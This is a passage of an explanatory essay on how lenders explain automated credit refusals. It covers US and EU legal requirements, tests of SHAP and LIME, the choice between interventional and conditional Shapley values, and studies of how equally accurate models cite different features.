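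The profession example is a real-world version of the letter that cites income for model B. Profession and income carry some of the same information, and the lender may sincerely see one as a sign of the other. The CFPB still wanted the lender to name the factor that was in the model.

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) gives three reasons: the agency now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, it is cutting back enforcement, and it sees no reliance on the guidance strong enough to justify keeping it. The notice calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and says some guidance might return.

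The withdrawal left the statute, the regulation and the commentary unchanged, and most of the circulars' guidance came from those texts. For example, under the comments on the sample forms, a lender that used factors not on the form's list does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor". The withdrawal removed the CFPB's application of the rules to particular cases, including the profession example and the footnote on validating post-hoc explanations. A lender could still lose a case on either point, because state attorneys general, other federal regulators and private plaintiffs can all bring claims under some of these laws, though a case from the CFPB is now less likely.

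The CFPB then amended Regulation B twice in 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the April rule removed liability for practices that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, lists the same three subjects and gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. The May rule cut back the data that lenders must report to the government about small-business loans and dropped "denial-reason data" from those reports. Neither summary mentions any change to the reasons that lenders must give applicants.

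### From attributions to reason codes

Applicants usually see reason codes, which are standard phrases that a lender keeps on file and puts in its letters, rather than feature attributions. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study for FinRegLab, describes how lenders turn attributions into codes. The lender first identifies the features that most raised the applicant's predicted risk compared with a reference point the lender has chosen. It then maps those features to codes, usually with software, although the mapping reflects the lender's judgement about what to disclose.

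This step includes grouping features, which can change the order of the reasons. Suppose a model's attributions show that an applicant lost 10 points for using too much of her card limit, 6 for mortgage payments that were 30 days late, 5 for payments 60 days late and 4 for payments 90 days late. Ranked separately, card use comes first. If the lender combines the three mortgage features under a single code for late mortgage payments, they total 15 points and card use drops to second. The grouped version may well be more helpful to the applicant, who probably thinks of her late payments as one problem. But the attributions are the same in both cases, and the main reason changes because of the lender's list of codes.

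The mapping to reason codes can also turn a correct attribution into a false reason. A lender running model B might use SHAP and correctly find that tax was the feature that counted, but have no reason code for tax. Its software would then use the nearest available code, income, and produce the false letter.

Lenders have more to compress when their models are complex. Blattner and colleagues ask how much is lost when a lender reduces 100, 1,000 or 10,000 features to four codes. They could not measure this because the company that supplied their data required them to hide some feature names, which made it impossible to map features to codes realistically. Their results therefore cover only the first step, finding the features.

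### Testing the tools on 3,000 refusals

Blattner and colleagues point out that the 2022 circular told lenders to validate their explanations but not how to do so. Their study offers two possible tests. They trained several models to predict default from US credit bureau records covering 2009 to 2017. One was a logistic regression, a traditional scoring model that uses a weighted sum of a few features. The most complex, a large neural network and a model that combines many small decision trees, used hundreds of features. They counted an applicant as refused if her predicted risk of default was above 10%.

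Five companies that sell explanation software each named the four features that contributed most to the refusal of 3,000 applicants. The researchers ran four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME on the same task.

The first test checked whether the model also refused another applicant whose values on the four cited features were as close as possible to the refused applicant's. If those features drove the refusal, it usually should. The second test changed the four cited features, in the refused applicant's favour where possible, and recalculated her predicted risk. Repeating both tests with four features chosen at random provided a benchmark.

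These were the average results on the complex models. The first row covers the four tools that ranked features by how much each one raised the applicant's risk, according to SHAP.

| How the four features were chosen | Similar applicants whom the model accepts | Change in predicted risk after improving the features | Refused applicants who then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | −4 percentage points | 13% |
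| LIME | 28% | +1 percentage point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

SHAP did well here, but LIME was little better than chance. On the logistic regression, all the tools beat the random benchmark in the first test. In the second, LIME reduced the predicted risk by 12 percentage points and SHAP by 7. This fits with LIME using a weighted sum as its surrogate.

Differences in how the tools ranked features complicate the table's comparison of SHAP and LIME. Two of the three LIME tools ranked features by the absolute size of their attributions, ignoring whether each feature had raised or lowered the risk. Two SHAP tools did the same, and 15% to 24% of their similar applicants were accepted, a much worse result than the other SHAP tools achieved. A feature with a large attribution in the applicant's favour cannot be a reason for refusing her, so a list that includes it wastes one of its four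 places. Some of LIME's poor results probably come from ranking by absolute size and would improve if the tools kept track of the sign. The failure still matters because commercial products made the same choice.

The first test checks whether the cited features go with refusal in the data, so redundant features pass it whether or not the model uses them. A tool that wrongly cites income for model B would get a perfect result on it, because everyone with the same low income paid the same low tax and model B refuses them all. The second test would expose the error, since raising income while leaving tax alone doesn't change model B's score. The second test is the one that matches the commentary's standard of "factors actually considered or scored".

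Blattner and colleagues also ran a harder version of the second test to address redundancy. For each cited feature, they found the feature most strongly correlated with it and improved that one instead. In every case, improving the features to which SHAP attributed the largest increases in risk lowered the predicted risk by more than improving their correlated counterparts did. With LIME, this was true only a little more than half the time. This is the study's best evidence that a tool can pick the right feature out of a cluster of similar ones, at least on average, though an average over 3,000 people does not guarantee that the letter to any one of them is right.

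The researchers also had no known answer to check the citations against, so they emphasise that they can rank the tools against each other and against the benchmarks but cannot confirm that the cited features are the most important ones. They advise reading a cited feature as standing for itself and for the features correlated with it. This is sensible as statistics, but it is hard to reconcile with a regulation that requires lenders to report the factor the system scored. A reader who takes "income" to mean "income or something correlated with it" still cannot tell whether the lender uses model A or model B.

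Even good tools often cited different features. On the complex models, two tools of the best-performing kind shared an average of 1.8 of their four features for the same applicant and model, while pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. Blattner and colleagues write that much of the disagreement among the accurate tools disappears once related features are grouped, but their figures support this only for very coarse groups. With 14 categories based on the type of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, agreement rises from 1.8 to just under 2.3 out of four. It reaches 3.1 when every feature falls into one of four loan types, but with so few categories, a good deal of agreement is automatic. A letter that gave the reason only as "credit cards" would agree with many others but might not be specific enough to be lawful.

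When the same tool explained different models, its explanations shared even fewer features. Between the two complex models, the best SHAP tools had an average overlap of 30%. This is not necessarily a fault, because different models can refuse the same person for different reasons, and the reasons for refusing an applicant may change when a lender retrains its model.

The study also looked at whether applicants could be helped to improve their chances, a purpose the CFPB gave for the notices. The researchers asked companies for changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. On the logistic regression, the proposed changes worked for 80% of applicants on average, but for only 36% and 27% on the two complex models. One tool succeeded for 98% of applicants on the tree-based model by suggesting an average of 235 changes each. US law does not require lenders to suggest such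 changes, and a letter can accurately report the four factors that counted most without showing the applicant how to get approved.

### What European law adds

In European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which sounds like more than a list of inputs. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have clarified this right.

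The first, *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), was decided in December 2023 and concerned who must explain a credit score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA outlined its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, arguing that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender would have to provide one without knowing the logic, while the agency that knows it would not.

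The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), addressed what an explanation must contain in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. A company must explain the operations even if they are complex. If it says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

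The explanation of the "procedure" must let the customer understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court ruled out both sending a complex formula, even if it states the complete rule, and describing every step of the computation in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. For a credit profile, the Court suggested, it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

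That is more than Regulation B demands, which lets a US lender state only "income" as the reason. Under the Court's suggestion, a company running model A would tell the refused applicant that she would have passed with an income of 40 instead of 30. That statement describes only a small part of the model's rule and is also true of model C, so it need not distinguish the two models.

A company running Model B could also write that people with an income of 40 pass. This would be true of everyone in the country with that income, because they all pay 16 in tax. But it would be false of an applicant whose income was changed to 40 in the records while her tax stayed at 12. The Court did not specify whether the other data should stay fixed or change as they normally would, so following its suggestion would not by itself reveal which input the model used. To meet the separate requirement to make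 clear which data it used, the company would have to mention tax.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer, here the lender, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

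Article 86 refers to the lender's procedure, of which the model is one part. A lender might explain that it refuses applicants who score below 80 without human review, and that low income was the main element of the decision. The US commentary similarly deals with the stage that an applicant failed. The wording of Article 86 does not require the lender to describe the steps inside the model. Courts will have to decide whether "main elements of the decision" means only the cited features or also includes some of the rule that connects them to the outcome.

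Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal left Article 86's date unchanged but would postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, this could delay its effect in practice.

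## Models with the same outputs that rely on different features

Model A uses income and model B uses tax, but they give every real applicant the same score, so no one can tell from past decisions which one a lender is running. A lender that must cite the factor its system scored therefore needs an explanation method that identifies income for A and tax for B. SHAP gives the two models different explanations only if it fills in missing features in a particular way.

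### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The refused applicant has an income of 30 and paid 12 in tax, while the population averages are 50 and 20. SHAP has to calculate an expected score from her income alone, which requires filling in a value for tax.

Interventional Shapley values fill it with tax figures from the whole population, regardless of her income. Conditional Shapley values use only the tax figures of people with her income, so under a 40% flat tax the figure is always 12. In symbols, if *S* is the group of revealed features, *x* is the applicant and *X* is a random member of the population, the expected scores are

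interventional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x* on *S*, *X* elsewhere)]

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) given that *X* matches *x* on *S*].

The interventional version is also called "marginal" or "off-manifold", and the conditional version is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the part of the space of possible inputs where real data lie, which in this example is the line where tax is 40% of income.

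| Features revealed | Model A, interventional | Model B, interventional | Either model, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Income only | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Tax only | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the interventional columns, only the feature that the model uses changes the expected score, so model A gets −40 for income and 0 for tax, and model B gets the reverse. In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first accounts for the whole 40-point drop, because the other can be inferred from it. Averaging over the two orders gives −20 for each feature in both models.

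Even with more data or better software, the conditional version could not distinguish A from B, because it uses a model's outputs only for applicants who could exist, and A and B give the same outputs for those applicants. Any explanation that depends only on a model's outputs for real cases has the same limitation.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used tools default to the interventional version. A lender that keeps the defaults will therefore usually get the version that separates A from B.

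### Applicants who do not exist

The interventional calculation distinguishes the models by combining the applicant's income with other people's tax. Someone in the records might have earned 15 and paid 6 in tax. The software combines that 6 with her income of 30, which creates an applicant who paid tax at 20%. Model A gives this applicant 60 points and model B gives 30. Nobody in the country pays tax at 20%, but the models give different scores only in cases like this one.

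Finding out which inputs a model uses requires some invented cases, because in this country nobody's income changes alone. It is harder to say how much weight these cases should have in explaining a real person's refusal. Models A and B are simple formulas that behave predictably for any pair of numbers, but a neural network trained only on people who pay 40% could give almost any output at 20%, because training never corrected its errors there. The interventional calculation would still include those outputs in its average.

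Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model whose third feature is always the product of the other two. If the explanation software keeps an applicant's first two values and draws the third from someone else, the combination will almost certainly break that rule. They conclude that explanations based on such artificial inputs are sensitive to properties of the model unrelated to what it learned from its data. They also cite work showing that a model can discriminate among real people and still get an explanation that makes it look fair, because it behaves differently on the artificial inputs.

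### The case for changing inputs independently

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional version by treating the model as a device whose inputs cause its output. They distinguish a feature of a person from the number that someone enters into the computer. A person's income determines their tax, but the computer stores income and tax as separate entries, so changing one doesn't change the other. To measure the effect of setting the income entry to 30, the software should therefore leave the distribution of the tax entry unchanged. A lender's system does sometimes receive mismatched entries, such as when a clerk mistypes a tax figure.

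The smallest example from Janzing and colleagues is a model that outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, in data where the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, each feature has a conditional Shapley value of ¼, so half the credit goes to a feature that the model ignores. Shapley values give zero to a feature that contributes nothing, but Janzing and colleagues explain that this property applies to the expected scores *v*(*S*), not to the model itself. Revealing *x*₂ changes the conditional expected score because it reveals *x*₁. The property therefore doesn't guarantee zero credit for a feature that the model ignores, though most users would assume it does.

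Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then approximated them by drawing the values of missing features from the whole population because that was easier. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was conceptually right, and that researchers who tried to bring SHAP closer to its definition were making it worse.

Their numerical evidence is weaker than this argument. They compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on linear models, some of them fitted to smartphone motion data, and defined the correct attribution for each feature as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional values came closer, but for a linear model this formula is the interventional Shapley value, so the test was bound to favor them.

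In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) ran a more practically relevant test. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a US lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then moved the top features to the population average one at a time, up to ten, and recalculated the predicted risk. Following the interventional ranking reduced the risk far more than following the other. Here too the test favours one side, because it changes each feature while holding the others fixed, which is the kind of change that interventional values measure. Still, the two rankings differ substantially on real loan data.

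The test does not show what would happen if applicants' circumstances changed. If the refused applicant's income rose to 40, her tax would rise to 16, and model B would accept her even though her income has an interventional Shapley value of zero. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, separates questions about the data, the model and the decision, and classes "How can I change my loan rejection?" as a question about the decision. The answer for the refused applicant depends on both how the model works and how income affects tax, but interventional Shapley values deliberately leave out the effect of income on tax.

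### The case for keeping to the data

If the lender replaced model A with model B, no applicant's score would change. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that the explanations should not change either. In their view, interventional Shapley values reflect how a model is written, while conditional values measure how its outputs depend on the information in each feature.

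This matters most for sensitive features. If a person's other details reveal their sex, a model can ignore the sex column and still treat men and women exactly as before. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained a second version to rely less on the sex column. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The second version's overall interventional value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both.

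Whether that zero is a failure, as Frye and colleagues regard it, depends on what the auditor wants to know. It is the right answer to whether the sex column affects the output, but it doesn't show whether the model's predictions differ between men and women. For a US refusal letter, the first question is the relevant one.

Chen and colleagues show the same disagreement with body mass index, a feature their model never received. The model predicted death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. Because body mass index was not an input, its interventional value was zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, it got credit because it correlates with the other features, and those features got less. They suggest that this could help an auditor detect a model that relies on stand-ins for an excluded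 sensitive feature, but add that a simple check of correlations can do this too.

Sarpong and Commey report a further objection from the literature on risk management, that interventional values can be implausibly large when features are highly correlated. For example, suppose a fraud check subtracts the income on a tax return from the income on an application and multiplies the difference by 100. Both figures are 50 on average and 30 for one applicant, so her score is 0, the same as the average score. Yet the interventional values are −2,000 for the application figure and +2,000 for the tax return figure. These values correctly reflect the model's arithmetic, but they are a strange explanation for an average score. If the two figures always match, the conditional values are both zero.

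Frye and colleagues also tested cases where they knew why a record was unusual. Each artificial record contained 20 noisy readings of a hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of records, the first five readings pointed to the opposite value from the other fifteen. A detector learned to identify these records with perfect accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it ranked those five readings highest. The interventional version got this wrong for about a quarter of the unusual records when there was little noise and about two-thirds when there was more. The conditional version made far fewer mistakes. The interventional calculation splices records together, and splicing two normal records often produces an unusual one, so each unusual record was compared with many spliced records that were also unusual.

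This is good evidence against using interventional values to explain what is odd about a record, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the detector, because the detector does react to the spliced records.

The conditional version is most clearly useful in science, where researchers use the model to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because the conditional values gave credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had left out. Interventional values also recovered more of the 40 when the researchers fitted a model that spreads its weights across correlated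 features. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the user wants an explanation that is "true to the model" or "true to the data". They add that the first is best for most uses of explainable AI, since the aim is usually to explain the model. This seems right for models A and B, as long as "true to the model" means that the explanation correctly shows which inputs the model uses.

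### Attempts to avoid the choice

Kumar and colleagues are less optimistic and call the choice a "catch-22". Besides the problem of invented inputs, they show that conditional values change when somebody adds a redundant column. For the model *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (3, 2), with independent features that each average zero, both versions give 3 to each feature. If somebody adds an exact copy of *x*₂ to the table, the conditional values become 4 for *x*₁ and 1 each for *x*₂ and its copy, although the model's outputs stay the same. Either column now reveals *x*₂, so *x*₁ is more often the last value needed to compute the product. Whether an auditor ranks *x*₁ well ahead of *x*₂ or equal to it would therefore depend on whether the table includes the copy.

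Exact copies are rare in real records, but near copies cause the same conflict. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, who worked at the US lender Discover, prove a general result. Measured by root mean square over the population, the conditional Shapley values of two models can't differ by more than the models' outputs do. No such limit holds in general for interventional values. In their example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the same hidden quantity plus small independent errors, and every feature averages zero. The model

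(1 + α)*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂ + *x*₃

gives nearly the same outputs for any α between 0 and 1. Its conditional values also stay close to *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Its interventional values are (1 + α)*x*₁, (1 − α)*x*₂ and *x*₃, so at α = 1 the second feature gets nothing.

Miroshnikov and colleagues call this instability and warn that it can cause problems for companies that retrain their models regularly. A lender might have to send different reasons after an update that changed hardly any scores. But at α = 1 the model has stopped using *x*₂, and an unchanged explanation would miss that. Miroshnikov and colleagues accept that the interventional version is appropriate when the goal is to explain the model itself.

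They propose grouping features that depend on each other and giving each group a single value. If the groups are independent of one another, the interventional and conditional versions give the same values. For the refused applicant, income and tax together get −40 under either version and either model. This value is accurate and may be all that some users need, but it no longer shows which of the two columns the model uses.

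*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) accepts much of the objection about invented inputs, although Blöbaum and Minorics were two of the three researchers who had earlier made the case for the interventional version. The method still changes inputs independently but discards combinations that fall outside a chosen region around the data. Where features are only loosely related, this removes the most extreme cases and leaves enough variety to show which inputs matter. It can't do both under a strict flat tax. As the region narrows to the line of real applicants, the only tax figure that can accompany an income of 30 is 12, and both models get −20 and −20 again.

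Causal versions of attribution produce a third result. The method in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diagram of which features cause which and passes credit back to the causes. If the diagram has income determining tax and the reference point is the average applicant, the method gives −40 for income and 0 for tax for both models. A refusal letter based on these scores would name the wrong input for model B. The method was built for biology, where researchers want to find the gene that controls the others. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that it can credit a feature absent from the model, and they describe the use of feature dependencies in attribution as "contested".

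In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight definitions of Shapley values that differ in how they represent missing features. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. None of the definitions made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. A lender therefore can't choose between the definitions by asking its analysts which one they find most convincing.

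### Keeping only the directions in which data vary

The same dilemma applies to gradients. Model A's gradient is (2, 0) and model B's is (0, 5), so the gradients distinguish the models, but only by measuring changes that would move the applicant off the line of real data. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that when data vary in far fewer directions than there are features, a model's behaviour on the data leaves its gradient explanation largely undetermined. The 40% tax rate in the lender's country also comes from their paper.

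Their remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the data. In the lender's records, a rise of 1 in income always comes with a rise of 0.4 in tax, so the data vary only in the direction (1, 0.4). Projecting a gradient *g* onto this direction gives

[*g* · (1, 0.4) / (1² + 0.4²)] × (1, 0.4).

The product *g* · (1, 0.4) is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.4 = 2 for model A and 0 × 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 2 for model B. Dividing this product by 1.16 and multiplying by (1, 0.4) gives about (1.72, 0.69) for both models.

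The projected explanation correctly describes how the score changes from one real applicant to another. It is also much harder to manipulate, as Anders and colleagues confirmed on image classifiers. However, it no longer shows whether the model uses income or tax, and even its ranking of the two depends partly on the units. If the lender recorded tax in hundreds instead of thousands, the direction would be (1, 4) and both models would get about (0.12, 0.47), with tax now ahead of income.

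On real data, researchers also have to estimate the directions. For simple images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. For a harder set of colour photographs, they had to train a separate neural network to learn the shape of the data, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

### What a difference in cited features proves

Two models must be different functions if their exact Shapley values differ for the same applicant, calculated with the same version of Shapley values and reference population. Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so two models that agree on every possible input, as A and C do, get the same values. An auditor can't conclude from differing explanations that the models differ if one explanation came from SHAP and the other from LIME, or if the reference populations were different. If the software estimates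 the values by sampling, the difference also has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Two models can have different interventional values solely because they score nonexistent applicants differently, as A and B do. If their conditional values differ, the models must give different scores to at least some real applicants, because the conditional calculation uses only real applicants. A conditional difference may therefore be more informative to an auditor who cares only about how changing the model affects applicants.

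Two models can have different top features even if each also uses the other's. For example, 1.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ and 0.9*x*₁ + 1.1*x*₂ both use both features but can rank them in opposite orders. To show that a model uses a particular feature, the auditor needs a non-zero interventional value for it. Such a value is possible only if the calculation included two inputs that differed in that feature alone and produced different outputs, which anyone can check by running the model on them. A non-zero conditional value shows only that the feature carries information about the score.

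Identical explanations prove much less, because different models can produce them. Conditional Shapley values are the same for A and B for every applicant in the country, and interventional values are the same for the average applicant, whose attributions are all zero under both models. Comparing interventional values for many applicants would reveal the difference between A and B, but it wouldn't test inputs beyond the range of the records. If nobody in the records earns more than 500, a model that doubles income up to 500 and gives everyone above that the same score has the same Shapley values as model A for every recorded applicant.

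## How often trained models cite different features for the same prediction

Models A and B are invented formulas that agree exactly on every real applicant. Trained models rarely agree so closely, so researchers usually compare models that are about equally accurate on the cases where they make the same decision. Explanations of those decisions often cite different features, but how often depends on which models the researchers compare and what they count as a difference. Even a high rate of difference doesn't show whether any of the explanations is wrong about its own model.

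### The set of near-equally accurate models

The Rashomon set is the collection of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing, and the statistician Leo Breiman introduced it to machine learning in 2001. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, give the usual definition, which amounts to

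*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε }.

*F* is the range of models considered, *L* is a model's average error, *f*\* is a reference model (usually the best one found), and ε is the tolerance. *L* is ideally an average over the whole population, but researchers estimate it on cases held back from training. The size of the set depends on all these choices. Spieker and colleagues trained models to predict what a car does in a traffic scene, and counted those with at least 95% of the best model's performance. All 100 of their boosted-tree models (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees) qualified, but only 32 of 116 neural networks did.

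A large Rashomon set, or set of near-equal models, doesn't necessarily mean a lot of disagreement. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the number of models in the set, how often they make different predictions about the same case, and how often they make the same prediction based on different features. They trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed in only one source of randomness. Compared with changing the order of the training data, changing the networks' starting weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets but more conflicting predictions.

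Redundant features enlarge the set because a model can shift weight from one to another at little cost in accuracy. In the flat-tax country it costs nothing. A model that scores income + 2.5 × tax, halfway between A and B, fits the records as well as either, and so does every other mixture of the two. For features that overlap only partly, suppose the best model is *x*₁ + *x*₂, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ. Shifting an amount *d* of weight gives (1 + *d*)*x*₁ + (1 − *d*)*x*₂. This changes each prediction by *d*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and adds

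2*d*²(1 − ρ)

to the mean squared error. At a correlation of 0.5 the added error is *d*², and at 0.98 it is 0.04*d*², so the same tolerance allows a shift five times as large.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how different training methods select one model from this range. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If two features are correlated, the one the first tree happens to use accounts for most of the information they share, which leaves less for the other to add. The Lasso keeps one of the correlated features and drops the rest. In a random forest, the trees train independently, so the features' shares even out as the number of trees grows. The paper's idealised formula for boosting predicts that the first feature is used 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much as the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times as much when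 ρ is 0.9. In the paper's experiments, the ratio was about 2 for the simplest trees and 1.3 for slightly deeper ones, so the formula seems right that boosting favours the first feature but seems to greatly overestimate by how much.

### Five models and 93,510 comparisons

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* measures the disagreement on 24 public datasets. For each dataset, it compares four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression, which is a linear model. Each model was trained with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. For the test cases where all five models predicted the same label, the paper ranks each model's features by SHAP and computes the rank correlation between each pair of rankings. Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

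The 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 cases, each compared across the ten possible pairs of five models. The rank correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of comparisons, and below 0.3 in 18.0%. The two models' top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons, but were entirely different in only 8.0%. The share of comparisons with a correlation below 0.5 ranged from 12% on a banknote dataset with four features to 61% on a text dataset with 856.

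Two tree-based models had an average rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On the Adult dataset of US census records, the study looked at 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class, and found that the top three features differed for 99.5% of them. XGBoost's explanations consistently cited marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's cited education, sex and age, so an auditor checking the top three for sex would find it only in the logistic regression.

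The second case is COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. For people whom both models rated high-risk, the main feature was prior convictions under XGBoost, with 38% of the weight, and age under logistic regression, with 42%. For one defendant, the study lists XGBoost's features in order as prior convictions, age, charge degree, juvenile felonies, and sex, and logistic regression's as age, prior convictions, sex, charge degree, and race. The study gives the rank correlation as 0.30, but these lists produce a figure between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on where one ranks the features that appear in only one list. A correlation in that range means that, by the study's own threshold, the two explanations do not substantially disagree. Yet the main reason has changed, which matters more than the correlation to a defendant or to an applicant reading a refusal letter.

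### What the study held equal

The five models agreed only on labels, so one could put a person's risk at 51% and another at 99% and they would still count as agreeing. The study defines two models as equivalent if they give every case in a dataset the same label, but the five models in its main experiment don't meet this definition. They all gave the same label in 68% of cases, and the experiment uses only those cases.

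Two models can easily make the same prediction about one person based on different features. Suppose one lender refuses people with low incomes and another refuses people with many late payments. Both will refuse an applicant who has both problems, and their refusal letters should cite different features. This can happen without any redundancy in the data, so the 35.4% doesn't estimate how often models like A and B, whose scores match, occur in practice.

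The models also differed slightly in accuracy. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy and XGBoost 82.7%, so logistic regression made about a fifth more errors. The study places all five models in the Rashomon set without giving a tolerance.

It also used different SHAP estimators for the two kinds of model, an exact method for trees and a sampling method for logistic regression. Sampling noise was small, at about a twentieth of the variation between models. A systematic difference between the estimators is harder to rule out. The study's appendix describes the tree values as conditional, but its formula for linear models gives interventional values. The two match if the features are independent, but can differ for the same model when some features are redundant. When the study repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME, which uses the same method for both kinds of model, the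 gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The study attributes this to LIME's use of linear surrogates, which is plausible, but the mismatch between SHAP estimators could also have contributed.

The study's central result comes from a smaller experiment meant to rule out training randomness as the cause of disagreement. On identical data, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of 0.37. Two runs of XGBoost with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000 on all 20 datasets, and the study concludes that training randomness explains none of the disagreement. The perfect correlation is suspicious because a seed matters only if training involves random choices. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost produced identical rankings for all 50 seeds when each tree used every row and every feature, so the experiment may have compared identical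 models.

A further comparison in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* fits this suspicion:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Two neural networks, which start from random weights, disagreed almost as often as a linear model and a tree-based one. The study acknowledges that this complicates its account. Apicella and colleagues likewise found that, among the sources of randomness they tested on tabular data, changing only the starting weights generally produced the least overlap in top features.

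The study also proves that the gap between tree-based and linear models persists no matter how much data there is, if features interact in the process being modelled. But with enough data, a tree-based model learns the interaction and a linear model cannot, so their scores for real people differ. The theorem therefore covers models that can be told apart by their outputs, which is an easier case than A and B.

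Spieker and colleagues describe a closer test, in which Müller and colleagues (2023) trained models from different starting points to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset. The models' explanations still disagreed significantly. The larger study still matters in practice, because a lender that picks XGBoost over logistic regression for its accuracy also changes which features its letters will cite.

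### Why no single ranking fits every retrained model

Caraker and colleagues ask whether one ranking of features could serve for every model that a training procedure might produce. They define three properties that such a ranking might have:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the models it describes.
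- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions that add up to the output.)

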